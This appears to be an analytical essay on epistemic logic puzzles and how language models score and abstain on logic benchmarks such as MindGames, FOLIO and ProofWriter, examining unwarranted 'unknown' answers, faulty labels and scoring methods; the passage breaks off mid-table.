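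For example, a coin has landed heads up, and Alice has seen it but Bob hasn't. The usual diagram has two possible worlds, heads and tails, which Alice can tell apart but Bob can't. In the diagram, Alice knows that Bob doesn't know how the coin landed. But the description leaves this open, because Alice may think that Bob peeked. Someone who relies on the diagram would therefore wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether Alice knows that Bob doesn't know.

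Artemov proves a general condition for when a single drawing is good enough. Let Γ be a consistent description, in a formal language that can express facts and who knows them. A drawing with its real world marked is an exact model of Γ if the statements true in that world are precisely the ones that Γ proves. Writing ⊢ for "proves", the theorem is:

Γ has an exact model if and only if, for every statement F, Γ ⊢ F or Γ ⊢ ¬F.

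So a single drawing can replace a description only when the description leaves no question underdetermined. In a marked drawing every statement is either true or false, so a description that proves exactly the true ones settles every question. For the converse, Artemov uses a standard construction, a huge model whose worlds are all the complete and consistent descriptions. If Γ settles every question, then Γ together with its consequences is one of those worlds. He argues that most descriptions of who knows what leave some questions unsettled.

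Artemov's formal version of the muddy children puzzle makes it common knowledge that each child knows whether each of the others is muddy, and that no child knows whether they are muddy themselves. He proves that this description, together with the actual arrangement of mud, settles every question about the situation before the father speaks. He also proves that the usual drawing of 2ⁿ worlds for n children exactly models the completed description and adds nothing to it, so the usual solution is justified.

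However, the theorem doesn't show that the English story entails the formal description. The story includes the premise that the children see one another's foreheads, but not that this is common knowledge. Artemov calls the translation straightforward, and it's the one everybody intends, but it adds premises that the story leaves unstated.

He also has a variant in which the description really is incomplete. The father says exactly how many children are muddy, but the story doesn't specify whether the children already knew about their own foreheads, perhaps from a mirror. No single drawing fits this story, but the question still has an answer. If the father says "two of you", a child who sees two muddy foreheads is clean and a child who sees one is muddy. "Not enough information" is the correct answer when asked what the children knew beforehand, but not when asked whether they know now.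 Similarly, the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George has an answer even though it doesn't state whether Anne is married.

Kripke models also assume that a person knows whatever is true in every world they consider possible. In *Knowing the Model*, Artemov (2016) calls this property "fully explanatory" and identifies Kripke models with the descriptions of knowledge that have it. He gives an example from arithmetic in which somebody knows the usual axioms but doesn't know a certain theorem, because nobody has found the proof. A Kripke model would need a world where the axioms hold and the theorem fails to represent this ignorance, but no such world exists.

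When a child in the standard puzzle says "I don't know", the child always lacks the information needed to answer. The phrase can't mean "I haven't worked it out yet", as it could for a mathematician asked about Fermat's Last Theorem before Wiles proved it. Scoring solvers, human or machine, with an answer key from a Kripke model therefore compares them to a reasoner who never overlooks anything that follows from what they know.

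### MindGames

A computer can produce endless variants of such puzzles together with their answers. In *MindGames*, Sileo and Lernould (2023) use a program that picks a few people and a setup that fixes who can see what. In one setup, everyone sees all foreheads but their own, and in another, a mirror lets them see their own too. In a third, each person knows only whether they themselves are thirsty, and in a fourth, the program chooses at random who sees whose playing card. The program then adds public announcements and a hypothesis about what somebody can know, which may concern another person's knowledge.

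The program writes each problem in both English and code. A separate program, SMCDEL, reads the code and checks whether the premises entail the hypothesis. The label is True if they do and False if they don't. False therefore covers both hypotheses that the premises contradict and those they leave open. A three-way logic test would label the open ones Unknown.

Two researchers in language processing each tried 50 problems per setup and averaged 94% correct. Most of their errors came from confusing "know whether" with "know that". For example, if Ben is clean and Ada can see him, she knows whether he is muddy, but she doesn't know that he is muddy. Their score shows that specialists can follow the problems, but not how well other people would do.

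The main experiments used now very old models, the GPT-3 family and a series of small open models called Pythia. Sileo and Lernould compared how probable each model found the continuations "True" and "False", so the models had no way to abstain. Larger models were not consistently better than chance, although the Pythia models improved with size when the prompt included five solved examples.

Sileo and Lernould's evidence on abstention comes from a brief informal trial in May 2023. They gave 20 randomly chosen problems to two OpenAI chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 got 12 right (60%) and GPT-4 got 14 (70%). Someone tossing a coin would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time. Sileo and Lernould remark that GPT-3.5 tended to answer that there was not enough information, while GPT-4 rarely did. They give no counts, so this early record of two models, now more than three years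 old, does not measure how often either one abstained.

They do print one full reply from each model, and the two replies are more informative than the scores.

### Herbert and Robert

GPT-3.5's problem involves three people, including Herbert, who can all see one another. Someone announces publicly that somebody's forehead is muddy, and then that Herbert knows whether somebody's forehead is muddy. The task is to decide whether this hypothesis is true or false: Herbert can now know that his own forehead is muddy.

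There are eight possible worlds, and the first announcement, that somebody is muddy, leaves seven. The second removes none, because Herbert already knows from the first that somebody is muddy. He knows that he himself is muddy only in the world where the other two are clean. In the remaining six, he sees at least one muddy forehead and can't tell whether his own is muddy, so the premises entail neither the hypothesis that he knows he is muddy nor its negation.

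GPT-3.5 replied that it was not possible to determine whether the hypothesis is true. This is correct on a three-way scale of true, false and unknown. The MindGames label is False because the premises don't entail the hypothesis, and Sileo and Lernould use the reply to illustrate GPT-3.5's habit of abstaining, which they treat as a weakness. But GPT-3.5 was asked whether the hypothesis was true or false, not whether the premises entailed it. Since the prompt didn't define "false" to include hypotheses that the premises leave open, the abstention was warranted.

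The model's explanation is worse than its verdict. It starts with the claim that nobody can tell whether Herbert's forehead is muddy. That is a different question, whose answer is "yes" in four of the seven worlds, while the answer to the original question is "yes" in only one. The next claim is that Herbert might know about his forehead from additional information that the premises don't provide. This is half right. He would need to see two clean foreheads, and the premises include the fact that he can see the others, but not what he sees.

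GPT-4's problem is much easier. Robert and one other person are in a room with a mirror. Someone announces that somebody's forehead is muddy, then announces twice that not everyone's is. The hypothesis is that Robert can now know whether everyone's forehead is muddy.

Robert can know the answer, because somebody has just announced it. GPT-4 repeated the announcement in its reply but still labelled the hypothesis False and wrote that Robert could not know for certain. It also switched to the question of whether Robert's own forehead is muddy, and got that wrong too, because Robert can look in the mirror. Even without a mirror, he could work it out by looking at the other person, since exactly one of the two is muddy.

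Both replies refer to missing information, but only GPT-3.5 abstained, leaving open whether Herbert knows. GPT-4 gave a definite but wrong answer, that Robert lacks information. Counting phrases such as "cannot know" or "cannot determine" would group the two replies together, so measuring abstention in these puzzles requires checking whether the reader or a character is supposed to lack the information.

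Both models also discussed whether the man's own forehead is muddy, which is the question in the famous puzzle but not in either of these problems. Two transcripts are weak evidence, but the models seem to have matched the problems to the famous puzzle and answered that instead.

### Knowing that somebody knows

Simpler questions make it easier to see what goes wrong. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen models on 13,000 short questions about knowledge and belief, with three possible answers: "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". One type of question is: "James knows that Mary knows that p. Does James know that p?", where p is a statement such as "QR codes come from Japan".

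The answer is yes, and the proof takes three lines. Write K_J for "James knows that" and K_M for "Mary knows that":

1. K_M p → p, because nobody can know something that isn't true.
2. K_J (K_M p → p), because James knows this about knowledge.
3. K_J K_M p → K_J p, because James draws the conclusion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, often answered "Undeterminable", citing a lack of direct evidence that James was aware of the fact. Suzgun and colleagues give its accuracy on these questions as 0% in their discussion and 100% in their table of results. Both figures can be correct if the discussion counts only "Yes" as correct while the table also accepts "Undeterminable", as their scoring rules for true statements allow. In that case, the difference between each model's two figures is its share of "Undeterminable" answers, which would be 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 16%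 for OpenAI's GPT-4o (83.4% in the discussion and 99.6% in the table), and about 1% for Meta's Llama 3 70B (95.4% and 96.8%).

"Undeterminable" would be the right answer to a similar question. If James knows that Mary knows *whether* the diner paid, he may not know the answer himself, only that she saw the card machine. The human specialists who solved the MindGames problems made most of their mistakes by confusing "knows that" with "knows whether", so a model could plausibly do the same. Suzgun and colleagues suggest a different explanation for some of the replies, that the model took "knowing" to require thorough understanding. The answer is wrong under either explanation, because somebody who knows that Mary knows a fact also knows the fact.

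Models also answered "undeterminable" when the prompt contained the answer. In one example, a user says they believe that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether they believe it, and GPT-4o answered "undeterminable." GPT-4o confirmed such first-person beliefs 98.2% of the time when they were true, but only 64.4% of the time when they were false. The older GPT-4 confirmed 93.4% of true beliefs and 22.0% of false ones. Across all models, the average confirmation rate for false beliefs was 54.4% when the believer was the user and about 81% when the believer was "James" or "Mary."

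One of the other question types suggests that excessive caution doesn't explain all these errors. When the user asked "Do I *really* believe that p?", the scoring rules accepted both "Yes" and "Undeterminable". For false beliefs the models still averaged only 44.7%, so more than half of their answers must have been "No" (apart from any that the scoring program couldn't read). In those answers, the models told users that they didn't hold a belief they had just stated. The models seem to have mostly judged whether the statement was true, and "Undeterminable" seems to have been a milder form of the same mistake.

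### Familiar stories and scrambled sight lines

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that some models solve the original muddy children puzzle almost perfectly. These models may reason well about knowledge, or they may have seen the puzzle many times. To separate these explanations, the researchers varied the story and the logic independently.

Three of the stories are classics: the muddy children, wise men with coloured hats, and islanders who don't know their own eye colour. Four more are new, and involve a building inspection, a health screening, Olympic gymnasts and a singing contest. The model plays one of ten characters. The prompt describes what that character sees and what everyone answered in earlier rounds, and the model must answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" about its own status.

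In the symmetric version, everyone sees everyone else. For example, a coach announces that at least one of ten gymnasts has reached the final. In round 1, the finalists said they knew their result and the others said they didn't. In round 2, the model's gymnast can see one finalist. The model's gymnast can't also be a finalist, because then the visible finalist would have seen another finalist and couldn't have known in round 1.

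In symmetric puzzles, if k characters have the status and the announcement is "at least q", those k characters know in round k − q + 1 and everybody else knows one round later. For Ada and Ben, that is round 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. A solver who knows this formula doesn't need to think about possible worlds.

The asymmetric version has no formula. Each character sees a random selection of the group, and the prompt includes a ten-by-ten grid of ones and zeros showing who sees whom. Some characters can see their own status, but the model's character never can. In one puzzle, at least 8 of 10 children are muddy. Child 0 sees five muddy children and one clean one, child 9. At most one more child can be clean, and it must be one of the four whose foreheads child 0 can't see: child 1, 6 or 8, or child 0 itself. To find out whether child 0 is clean, one has to check the grid to see who could see whom, then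 work through the answers from rounds 1 and 2.

Gabay and colleagues always asked in the round when the character first has enough information. The character's own earlier answers were all "I don't know", so a model that copied them would be wrong every time. They wrote 100 puzzles for each story and version, 1,400 in all, and tried nine models. They dropped four from the main analysis for doing no better than guesswork on the symmetric muddy children: GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Mistral Small and OLMo 3 7B, which scored between 46% and 52%. (OLMo hardly abstained. It answered "No" 99% of the time.)

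For the other five they report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels Yes and No. Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with the share of puzzles with that answer that it got right. A perfect score is 1. On the asymmetric puzzles, where 60% of the answers are Yes, tossing a coin would score about 0.49.

| Model | Classic story, symmetric | New story, symmetric | Classic story, asymmetric | New story, asymmetric |
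|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Changing the story barely affected four of the five models as long as the logic stayed symmetric, so they can't have been relying on memorised wording. Changing who sees whom made all five perform much worse. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by recognising a familiar kind of problem and applying its solution, and that they are much weaker at working out who knows what from scratch.

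The researchers acknowledge that the asymmetric puzzles are also harder, so unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. But with at least 8 of 10 children muddy, there are only 56 possible worlds (one with no clean child, ten with one and 45 with two), and a patient person could work through them on paper using the same method that works for Ada and Ben.

How often did the models say "I don't know", which was never correct? Gabay and colleagues give no count, but the lowest scores put limits on it. A macro F1 of 0.04 on these puzzles is possible only if Claude Opus 4.6 answered at most about 7 in 100 correctly. If it had always committed to Yes or No, it would have been wrong on the other 93, which is hard to manage without knowing the answers. It almost certainly said "I don't know" to most of them. The same goes for GPT-5-nano on the new stories, where at most about 13 in 100 answers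 can have been right. (Badly formatted replies would lower the scores too, but the researchers found that their simple format check was sufficient for every model.)

No such conclusion follows from scores around 0.5 or 0.6. A model could get them by guessing, or by solving some puzzles and abstaining on the rest. Gabay and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did worse on the classic stories than on the new ones because the classic stories set off misleading associations. But random guessing would score higher than 0.34, so GPT-5 could have raised its score on the new stories partly by guessing more often. Counting its "I don't know" answers would show whether it did.

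The prompt's format may have encouraged abstention. It asked for the answer on the first line and the explanation below it, so a model that doesn't reason privately before replying had to answer before working anything out, and "I don't know" was then an honest answer. If Claude Opus 4.6 ran without private reasoning, that could explain why it did poorly even on the symmetric puzzles, which were easy for the other four models. These scores are for models from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

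Every puzzle in this test has a definite answer, so a model isn't penalized for never saying "I don't know", and OLMo scored about as well as GPT-4 with a stream of "No" answers. The test could also detect unwarranted answers by asking some of the same questions in round 1, when most characters really don't know and the prompt contains no earlier answers to copy.

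## Wrong "unknown" answers on logic tests

The puzzles about scrambled sight lines all have definite answers, so they can't be used to test whether a model abstains at the right times. Testing that requires some questions that the premises settle and some that they don't. FOLIO and ProofWriter, two widely used logic tests with the answers "true," "false" and "unknown," include both kinds.

Experts wrote the FOLIO items. Each one has a handful of English premises, a conclusion, and a translation into first-order logic, a formal language that combines predicates such as Person(x) with connectives such as "and" and quantifiers such as "all". Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, count 460 True, 351 False and 393 Unknown among 1,204 items, so a model that always answered "unknown" would get about a third of them right. (Some researchers call the third label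 "Uncertain".)

A program generates the ProofWriter items from short, stilted sentences such as "If something is furry then it is quiet." One part of the collection follows the open-world assumption and therefore uses all three labels. The items have many more premises than FOLIO's and can need long proofs, but they include every fact the proof requires. FOLIO's human-written items are about people, books and airports, and leave some facts for the reader to supply.

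### Harry reads "Walden"

In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a language model translated the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic. A conventional theorem prover, Prover9, then did all the reasoning and returned True, False or Uncertain. The model translated each item ten times, and Prover9's most common result became the answer.

The language models tested are long out of date (the strongest was a GPT-4 from June 2023). But the experiment isolates missing premises unusually well, because a prover uses only the formulas it receives, and anyone can read those formulas to see which premises are missing.

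One FOLIO item includes these premises:

- When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge.
- Harry read the book "Walden".

Does Harry gain knowledge? Any reader would say so. GPT-4 translated the premises roughly like this:

- For all x and y: if Person(x), Reads(x, y) and Book(y), then Gains(x, Knowledge).
- Reads(Harry, Walden).

Prover9 correctly returned Uncertain for these formulas because they omit the premise that Harry is a person. If Harry is a parrot, both formulas can be true while the conclusion is false.

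Adding Person(Harry) wouldn't have been enough, though, because the formulas also lack Book(Walden). The two gaps have different causes. FOLIO doesn't state that Harry is a person, which every reader assumes, but it does state that Walden is a book, and GPT-4 left that out of the formulas.

Olausson and colleagues found many losses of the second kind. GPT-4 turned "was a Nazi German politician" into the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician, so nothing implied that the man was German. Given the premises that all squares have four sides and that all four-sided things are shapes, GPT-3.5 wrote FourSides in one formula and FourSided in the other, so Prover9 couldn't conclude that squares are shapes.

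Another item requires the reader to assume that somebody called KiKi is an animal. Olausson and colleagues concede that this item could be considered ambiguous, although they think most readers would make the assumption. Here too, the translation had a further fault. It used unrelated predicates for "Jane likes it" and "Jane does not like it", so the two could not produce the contradiction that the intended proof needs.

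On ProofWriter, where the text leaves nothing out and the sentences are easy to translate, GPT-4 with the prover got 98.3% of the labels right, 26 points more than with step-by-step reasoning in English. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% even for the longest proofs. On FOLIO the same combination got 72.5%. The prover applied the same logical rules to both datasets, so the difference must come from what the formulas contained.

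### What a missing fact can and can't change

When GPT-4 reasoned step by step in English and chose a label itself, it got 75.3% of 182 FOLIO items right. This differs from its score with the prover by about three points, which could easily be chance, but GPT-4 made different mistakes with each method.

The prover route returned "Uncertain" on 57% of the items, and step-by-step reasoning did so on 41%. The prover route had higher precision, the share of a method's True or False answers that are correct, at 93% compared with 81% for step-by-step reasoning. But it correctly labelled only 60% of the items whose official label was True or False, a measure called recall, while step-by-step reasoning correctly labelled 75%.

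These percentages imply rough counts for each kind of error. Step-by-step reasoning made 45 errors, of which about 25 were unwarranted "uncertain" answers and about 20 were wrong commitments. The prover route made 50 errors, of which about 42 were unwarranted "uncertain" answers and only about 5 were wrong commitments. (In the remaining cases, Prover9 rejected the formulas because of faulty syntax.)

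Why do missing facts lower recall but leave precision high? Under strict entailment, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, so whatever follows from the incomplete formulas would also follow from the complete ones. Losing a fact can turn True or False into Unknown, which lowers recall, but it can't turn True into False or Unknown into True. If the remaining formulas are accurate, every definite answer is still correct. (The prover route fell short of 100% because translations sometimes distort a premise as well as shorten it. The models had particular trouble with "either … or".)

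Supplying an unstated premise is riskier, because the premise may be wrong or the test may not allow it. One test item states that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, along with some facts about other animals' teeth, and the model must decide whether platypuses are reptiles. Reasoning in English, GPT-4 wrote that nothing in the premises suggested that they were, and then answered False. The official answer is Uncertain, because the premises don't rule out a mammal being a reptile.

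FOLIO is hard to defend here. To be marked correct, a reader has to assume that Harry is a person without also assuming that mammals aren't reptiles, even though anyone who takes the first for granted would take the second for granted too.

The same thing happens in an item about Mike, an international student in the United States. The premises state that students with an F1 visa must apply for CPT or OPT (two kinds of work permission) if they want to work, and that Mike must apply for CPT. GPT-4 concluded that he has an F1 visa. Olausson and colleagues point out that this reverses the rule, since the premises don't state that *only* F1 students need CPT. But in reality only F1 students can get CPT, so someone who knows American visa rules could correctly conclude that Mike has an F1 visa, which FOLIO marks as wrong.

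"Uncertain" is the right answer to all three items under strict entailment, but it is wrong for Harry and the platypuses by the typical reader's standard. Some of the prover route's 42 unwarranted "uncertain" answers therefore count as mistakes only because FOLIO doesn't follow strict entailment on those items.

### Proofs that the model didn't find

Step-by-step reasoning also produced unwarranted "uncertain" answers, but usually for a different reason. In one item, GPT-4 had to decide whether a Greyhound is a Boeing 707, given these premises:

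- Anything that can carry several passengers isn't empty.
- All airlines can carry several passengers.
- All planes are empty.
- All Boeing 707s are planes.
- If Greyhound isn't an airline, there are no Greyhound planes.

The premises are silly, but they imply that the answer is False. Suppose that Greyhound is a Boeing 707. Then it is a plane, so it is empty, so it can't carry several passengers, so it isn't an airline. But then there are no Greyhound planes, which contradicts the supposition.

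In one attempt, GPT-4 wrote that the premises contained no direct or indirect information linking Greyhounds to Boeing 707s, and answered that the matter was uncertain. A proof existed, but GPT-4 failed to find it. None of its ten attempts started by supposing the conclusion, the step that makes the proof easy.

Another item resembles the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George. Rose is young or a student, and the task is to show that she is human. If she is a student, she is human, because all students are. If she is young, she doesn't teach. A person either studies or teaches, so she studies, which makes her a student and therefore human. GPT-4 solved the first case but then wrote that it couldn't tell what followed if Rose was young.

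(A careful reader might object that "a person either studies or teaches" applies to Rose only if she is a person, which is almost what one is trying to prove. FOLIO's official formula avoids the problem by dropping the word "person", so that everything in the universe either studies or teaches. The prover route failed on this item because its formulas didn't state that Rose was human.)

Adding a fact can fix the "uncertain" error on Harry's item, but it wouldn't help with Greyhound, because GPT-4 already had all the premises it needed.

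### Faults in the test

The two routes agreed on surprisingly few mistakes. At least one of them was wrong on 74 items, but both were wrong on only 21. Olausson and colleagues examined those 21 and found that 16 were ambiguous or faulty:

- Five had an official translation that misrepresented a premise, which made the label wrong.
- Four depended on the reader's guessing that a name belonged to an animal.
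- Four contained a sentence fragment in place of a premise.
- Two said that Ben is "either from The Simpsons or funny" and meant that he couldn't be both.
- One had a misworded conclusion.

Only five of the shared errors were therefore on sound items. Before the experiment, the researchers had removed 22 of the original 204 items, including 8 whose official label didn't match what the official formulas entail. They didn't examine in the same way the items that only one route got wrong, so more items may be faulty.

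A small number of seemingly unwarranted "unknown" answers on FOLIO is hard to interpret because the official labels may be wrong. When a theorem prover and a language model both disagree with a label, it makes sense to check the label first.

In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) tested two models on 203 FOLIO items with plain step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini scored 75.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 75.6%, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in 2023 on a slightly cleaner set. The researchers then had another model sort each model's errors on training items into categories and write advice about the most common ones. Adding that advice to the prompt raised accuracy to 81.3% and 82.5%, respectively.

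These models may have learned FOLIO's conventions from the advice, much as unschooled adults understood what kind of question they were facing when asked to imagine a distant planet. The advice could also have made the models check their work more carefully. The overall scores are consistent with either explanation. A page or two of advice was probably too little to teach the models logic.

### Which errors remain in a newer system

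*Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., July 2026) has the clearest recent breakdown of errors. It presents HexLogicAgent, a system that guides a language model through several stages. For a statement such as "all acts of repaying debts are just", the system first sets out six related possibilities: all are just, none are, some are, some aren't, either all or none are, and only some are. It then translates the premises into logic, tries to prove both the statement and its negation, and checks the results against each other.

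Running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, HexLogicAgent made the following errors across five logic tests, including FOLIO and ProofWriter:

| Official label | System's answer | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | 36.0% |
| False | Unknown | 28.4% |
| Unknown | False | 15.5% |
| Unknown | True | 9.0% |
| True | False | 5.8% |
| False | True | 5.4% |

Unwarranted "unknown" answers thus made up 64.4% of the errors, and the system rarely confused True with False. If a model guessed at random on a test with equal numbers of the three labels, only a third of its errors would be unwarranted "unknown" answers, so the system leans towards abstaining.

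These percentages are shares of the system's errors, not of all its answers, and it made few errors on some tests. It got 95.5% of the ProofWriter items right, so unwarranted "unknown" answers affected fewer than 3 items in 100. On FOLIO, where it got 87.7% right, they affected about 8 in 100. A score of 87.7% on 204 items means about 25 errors, and Olausson and colleagues had identified 24 items with doubtful labels or wording in a set of that size. Nobody has shown that the system's errors were on those items, but Zhang and colleagues' breakdown treats every official label as correct, so a wrong label could make a correct answer count as an error.

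The breakdown describes HexLogicAgent, not DeepSeek-V3.2 alone. Several of the system's rules return Unknown by default. For example, it returns Unknown if it proves the statement but fails to refute the negation, and a second check finds a fault in the proof. If it seems to have proved both the statement and its negation, it checks the related possibilities and returns Unknown when they don't resolve the conflict. These rules are sensible, but they turn many kinds of failure into the same answer. Without a matching breakdown for DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, we can't tell how much of the abstention comes from the model and how much from the rules.

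### How abstaining passes for consistency

Some researchers judge models by consistency instead of accuracy, because they can check it without an answer key. A model fails this check if it says the premises entail both a statement and its negation. But a model can pass by never saying that the premises entail anything.

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, measure this problem by asking a model two questions: do the premises entail H, and do they entail ¬H? The model may answer only YES or NO. Let p(H) be the probability it gives to YES on the first question, and p(¬H) the probability it gives to YES on the second. The commitment score is their sum:

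c(H) = p(H) + p(¬H)

Consistent premises can't entail both a statement and its negation, so the two probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 1. Mohammad and Hasan therefore measure contradiction as the excess over 1:

v(H) = max(0, c(H) − 1)

If c(H) is at most 1, then c(H) − 1 is at most zero, so v(H) is zero however badly the model reasons. For example, a model that gives YES a probability of 5% on every question has a commitment score of 0.10 and therefore a perfect contradiction score, even though it never affirms anything.

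Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, came close to doing this on FOLIO's 204 validation items. Its average contradiction was 0.025, the lowest of the four models in the main test, but its average commitment score was only 0.115. The researchers counted a commitment to True or False when one probability reached 0.60 and exceeded the other by at least 0.10. The model committed on 15 items (7.4% coverage) and was right on 12 of them, but 15 items are too few to show much.

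TinyLlama, a smaller model, did the opposite. It had a coverage of 79.4% and an average commitment score of 1.698. It leaned towards YES whatever the question, so it contradicted itself to some degree on every item. Yet the two models' overall accuracy was similar, at 38.2% for Qwen2.5-3B and 34.3% for TinyLlama.

A low commitment score can be correct. When an item's right label is Unknown, the correct answer to both questions is NO, so the ideal score is 0. The ideal score is 1 for settled items, which make up about two-thirds of these FOLIO items, so a perfect reasoner would average roughly 0.66. Mohammad and Hasan present an average of 1 as ideal, which would be right only for a test without Unknown items.

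The right average also doesn't prove that a model reasons well. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged 0.674, almost exactly what a perfect reasoner would, but labelled only 40.2% of the items correctly. Comparing how often a model abstains on settled and unsettled items is more informative. Qwen2.5-3B abstained on 92% to 97% of items, whether the official label was True, False or Uncertain, so its abstentions had almost nothing to do with the premises.

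The main test covered four small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Mohammad and Hasan later added two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model committed to an answer less often, with coverage falling from 30.9% to 7.4% in one and from 56.9% to 39.6% in the other. Two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend, and today's leading assistants are far larger. All six models also had to answer without reasoning first. The algebra applies to models of any size, but we can't infer from the coverage figures how a leading assistant behaves.

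### Asking about the negation as well

Labelling both H and ¬H Unknown is perfectly consistent, so a procedure that only checked consistency would accept a model that always abstained. Huang and colleagues designed theirs to keep asking questions in that case:

1. Ask the model to label H, and separately to label ¬H. If one label is True and the other False, accept them.
2. If either label is Unknown, ask about that side again. The model must name the missing premise if it stays with Unknown.
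3. If exactly one side now has a definite label, derive the other side's label from it.
4. If both sides are still Unknown, ask two yes-or-no questions: do the premises entail H, and do they entail ¬H? Answer True after "yes" and "no", False after "no" and "yes", and Unknown otherwise.
5. If both sides have definite labels that clash, ask the model to choose between them.

The two yes-or-no questions, whether the premises entail H and whether they entail its negation, are meant to separate correct "unknown" answers from wrong ones. They remove "unknown" as an option, whereas another experiment adds that option to FOLIO items. If the premises leave H open, the model should answer "no" to both questions. If it had been using "unknown" as a safe default, it may now answer "yes" to one of them.

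Huang and colleagues tried this on FOLIO's 204 validation items with two assistants:

| | GPT-5.2, asked once | GPT-5.2, full procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked once | Claude Sonnet 4.5, full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |
| "Unknown" on settled items | 41.5% | 36.3% | 72.6% | 53.3% |
| "Unknown" on unsettled items | 88.4% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 69.6% |
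| Average number of questions | 1 | 4.36 | 1 | 4.91 |

When asked each question once, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "unknown" almost as often when the premises settled the answer as when they didn't, and nearly two-thirds of its "unknown" answers were wrong. GPT-5.2 distinguished the two cases much better, but nearly half of its "unknown" answers were still wrong.

With the procedure, GPT-5.2 gave fewer unwarranted "unknown" answers and as many warranted ones as before. The procedure also removed 26 unwarranted "unknown" answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the number of unsettled items that model gave a definite label rose from 13 to 21. The gap between its "unknown" rates on unsettled and settled items still widened from about 9 percentage points to 16, so the procedure did more than make the model answer "unknown" less often on all items.

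In earlier versions of the procedure, Huang and colleagues gave the model a general instruction not to answer "unknown." This didn't reliably reduce such answers and sometimes caused errors on items whose premises don't settle the answer. The final procedure therefore discourages "unknown" mainly after the model has abstained.

The starting scores are surprisingly low, probably because of the test format. The models received logical formulas instead of English and had to return a label without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 had scored higher in 2023 on the English version when it could reason step by step. Huang and colleagues warn that their figures don't represent the models' best performance, and a model that reasons first may have far fewer wrong "Unknown" answers for the procedure to correct. They also didn't compare the procedure with asking the original question four or five times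 and taking the most common answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

The procedure also wouldn't let the model conclude that Harry has knowledge. Its prompts tell the model to use only the stated premises, so if these don't include "Harry is a person", "unknown" is the correct answer. At best, the model would name that as the missing premise in step 2, and a reader could see that it was safe to add. Huang and colleagues' results don't show how often the models named the right premise.

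## What happens when "unknown" is offered as an answer

Huang and colleagues' procedure removes "unknown" as an available answer after a model has given it. An experiment can also do the reverse by asking questions that have definite answers, adding "unknown" to the options, and counting how many definite answers change to "unknown".

In *WAKENLLM*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) took cases where a model had wrongly answered "unknown" or couldn't explain why "unknown" was right. They told six models about their mistakes and asked again, and the models corrected between 4% and 69% of the cases, depending on the model and the test. They revised the study in 2026 as *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact*, with newer models and controlled experiments. They now argue that many "unknown" answers appear because the option is offered, and that such answers don't reliably show what the model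 could have worked out.

### Two options, then three

The main experiment uses 250 items labelled True and 250 labelled False from each of two tests, FOLIO and FLD. FLD items are generated by a program, and each consists of a list of facts in bizarre vocabulary, most of them irrelevant, and a conclusion to prove or refute. Three lightweight commercial models answered every item twice, once with the options "True" and "False" and once with a third option, "Unknown" (or "Uncertain" for FOLIO). They wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Because every item is labelled True or False, every "Unknown" or "Uncertain" counts as an error.

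| | Right, two options | Right, three options | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models abstained on 34.5% of the items. On a separate set of items whose official label is Unknown, they answered "unknown" 85.1% of the time, so they weren't choosing it regardless of the item.

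The exact percentages are doubtful for two reasons. Ling and colleagues report that the models, which ran on a partner company's own servers, performed very differently from the public versions. FOLIO also has faulty labels. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a re-check that corrected 8.4% of all labels and marked the items whose answer depends on unstated background knowledge.

### What a lucky guess is worth

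Suppose someone takes a true-or-false test with 100 questions. She can work out 60 of them and tosses a coin for the other 40, so she scores about 80. If she is then allowed to answer "unknown" and does so for the 40 she can't work out, she scores 60. Her score drops by about 20 points, even though she can solve as many questions as before.

The same thing could be happening to the models. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy a with two options is

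a = s + (1 − s)/2, which gives s = 2a − 1.

In percentages, the share it really solves is twice its accuracy minus 100. Ling and colleagues don't apply this correction to their two-option scores, but it takes only their published figures:

| | Solved, two options (estimate) | Right, three options | Right minus wrong, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 56.8% | 53.0% | 48% |
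| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 23.8% | 23.2% | 16% |
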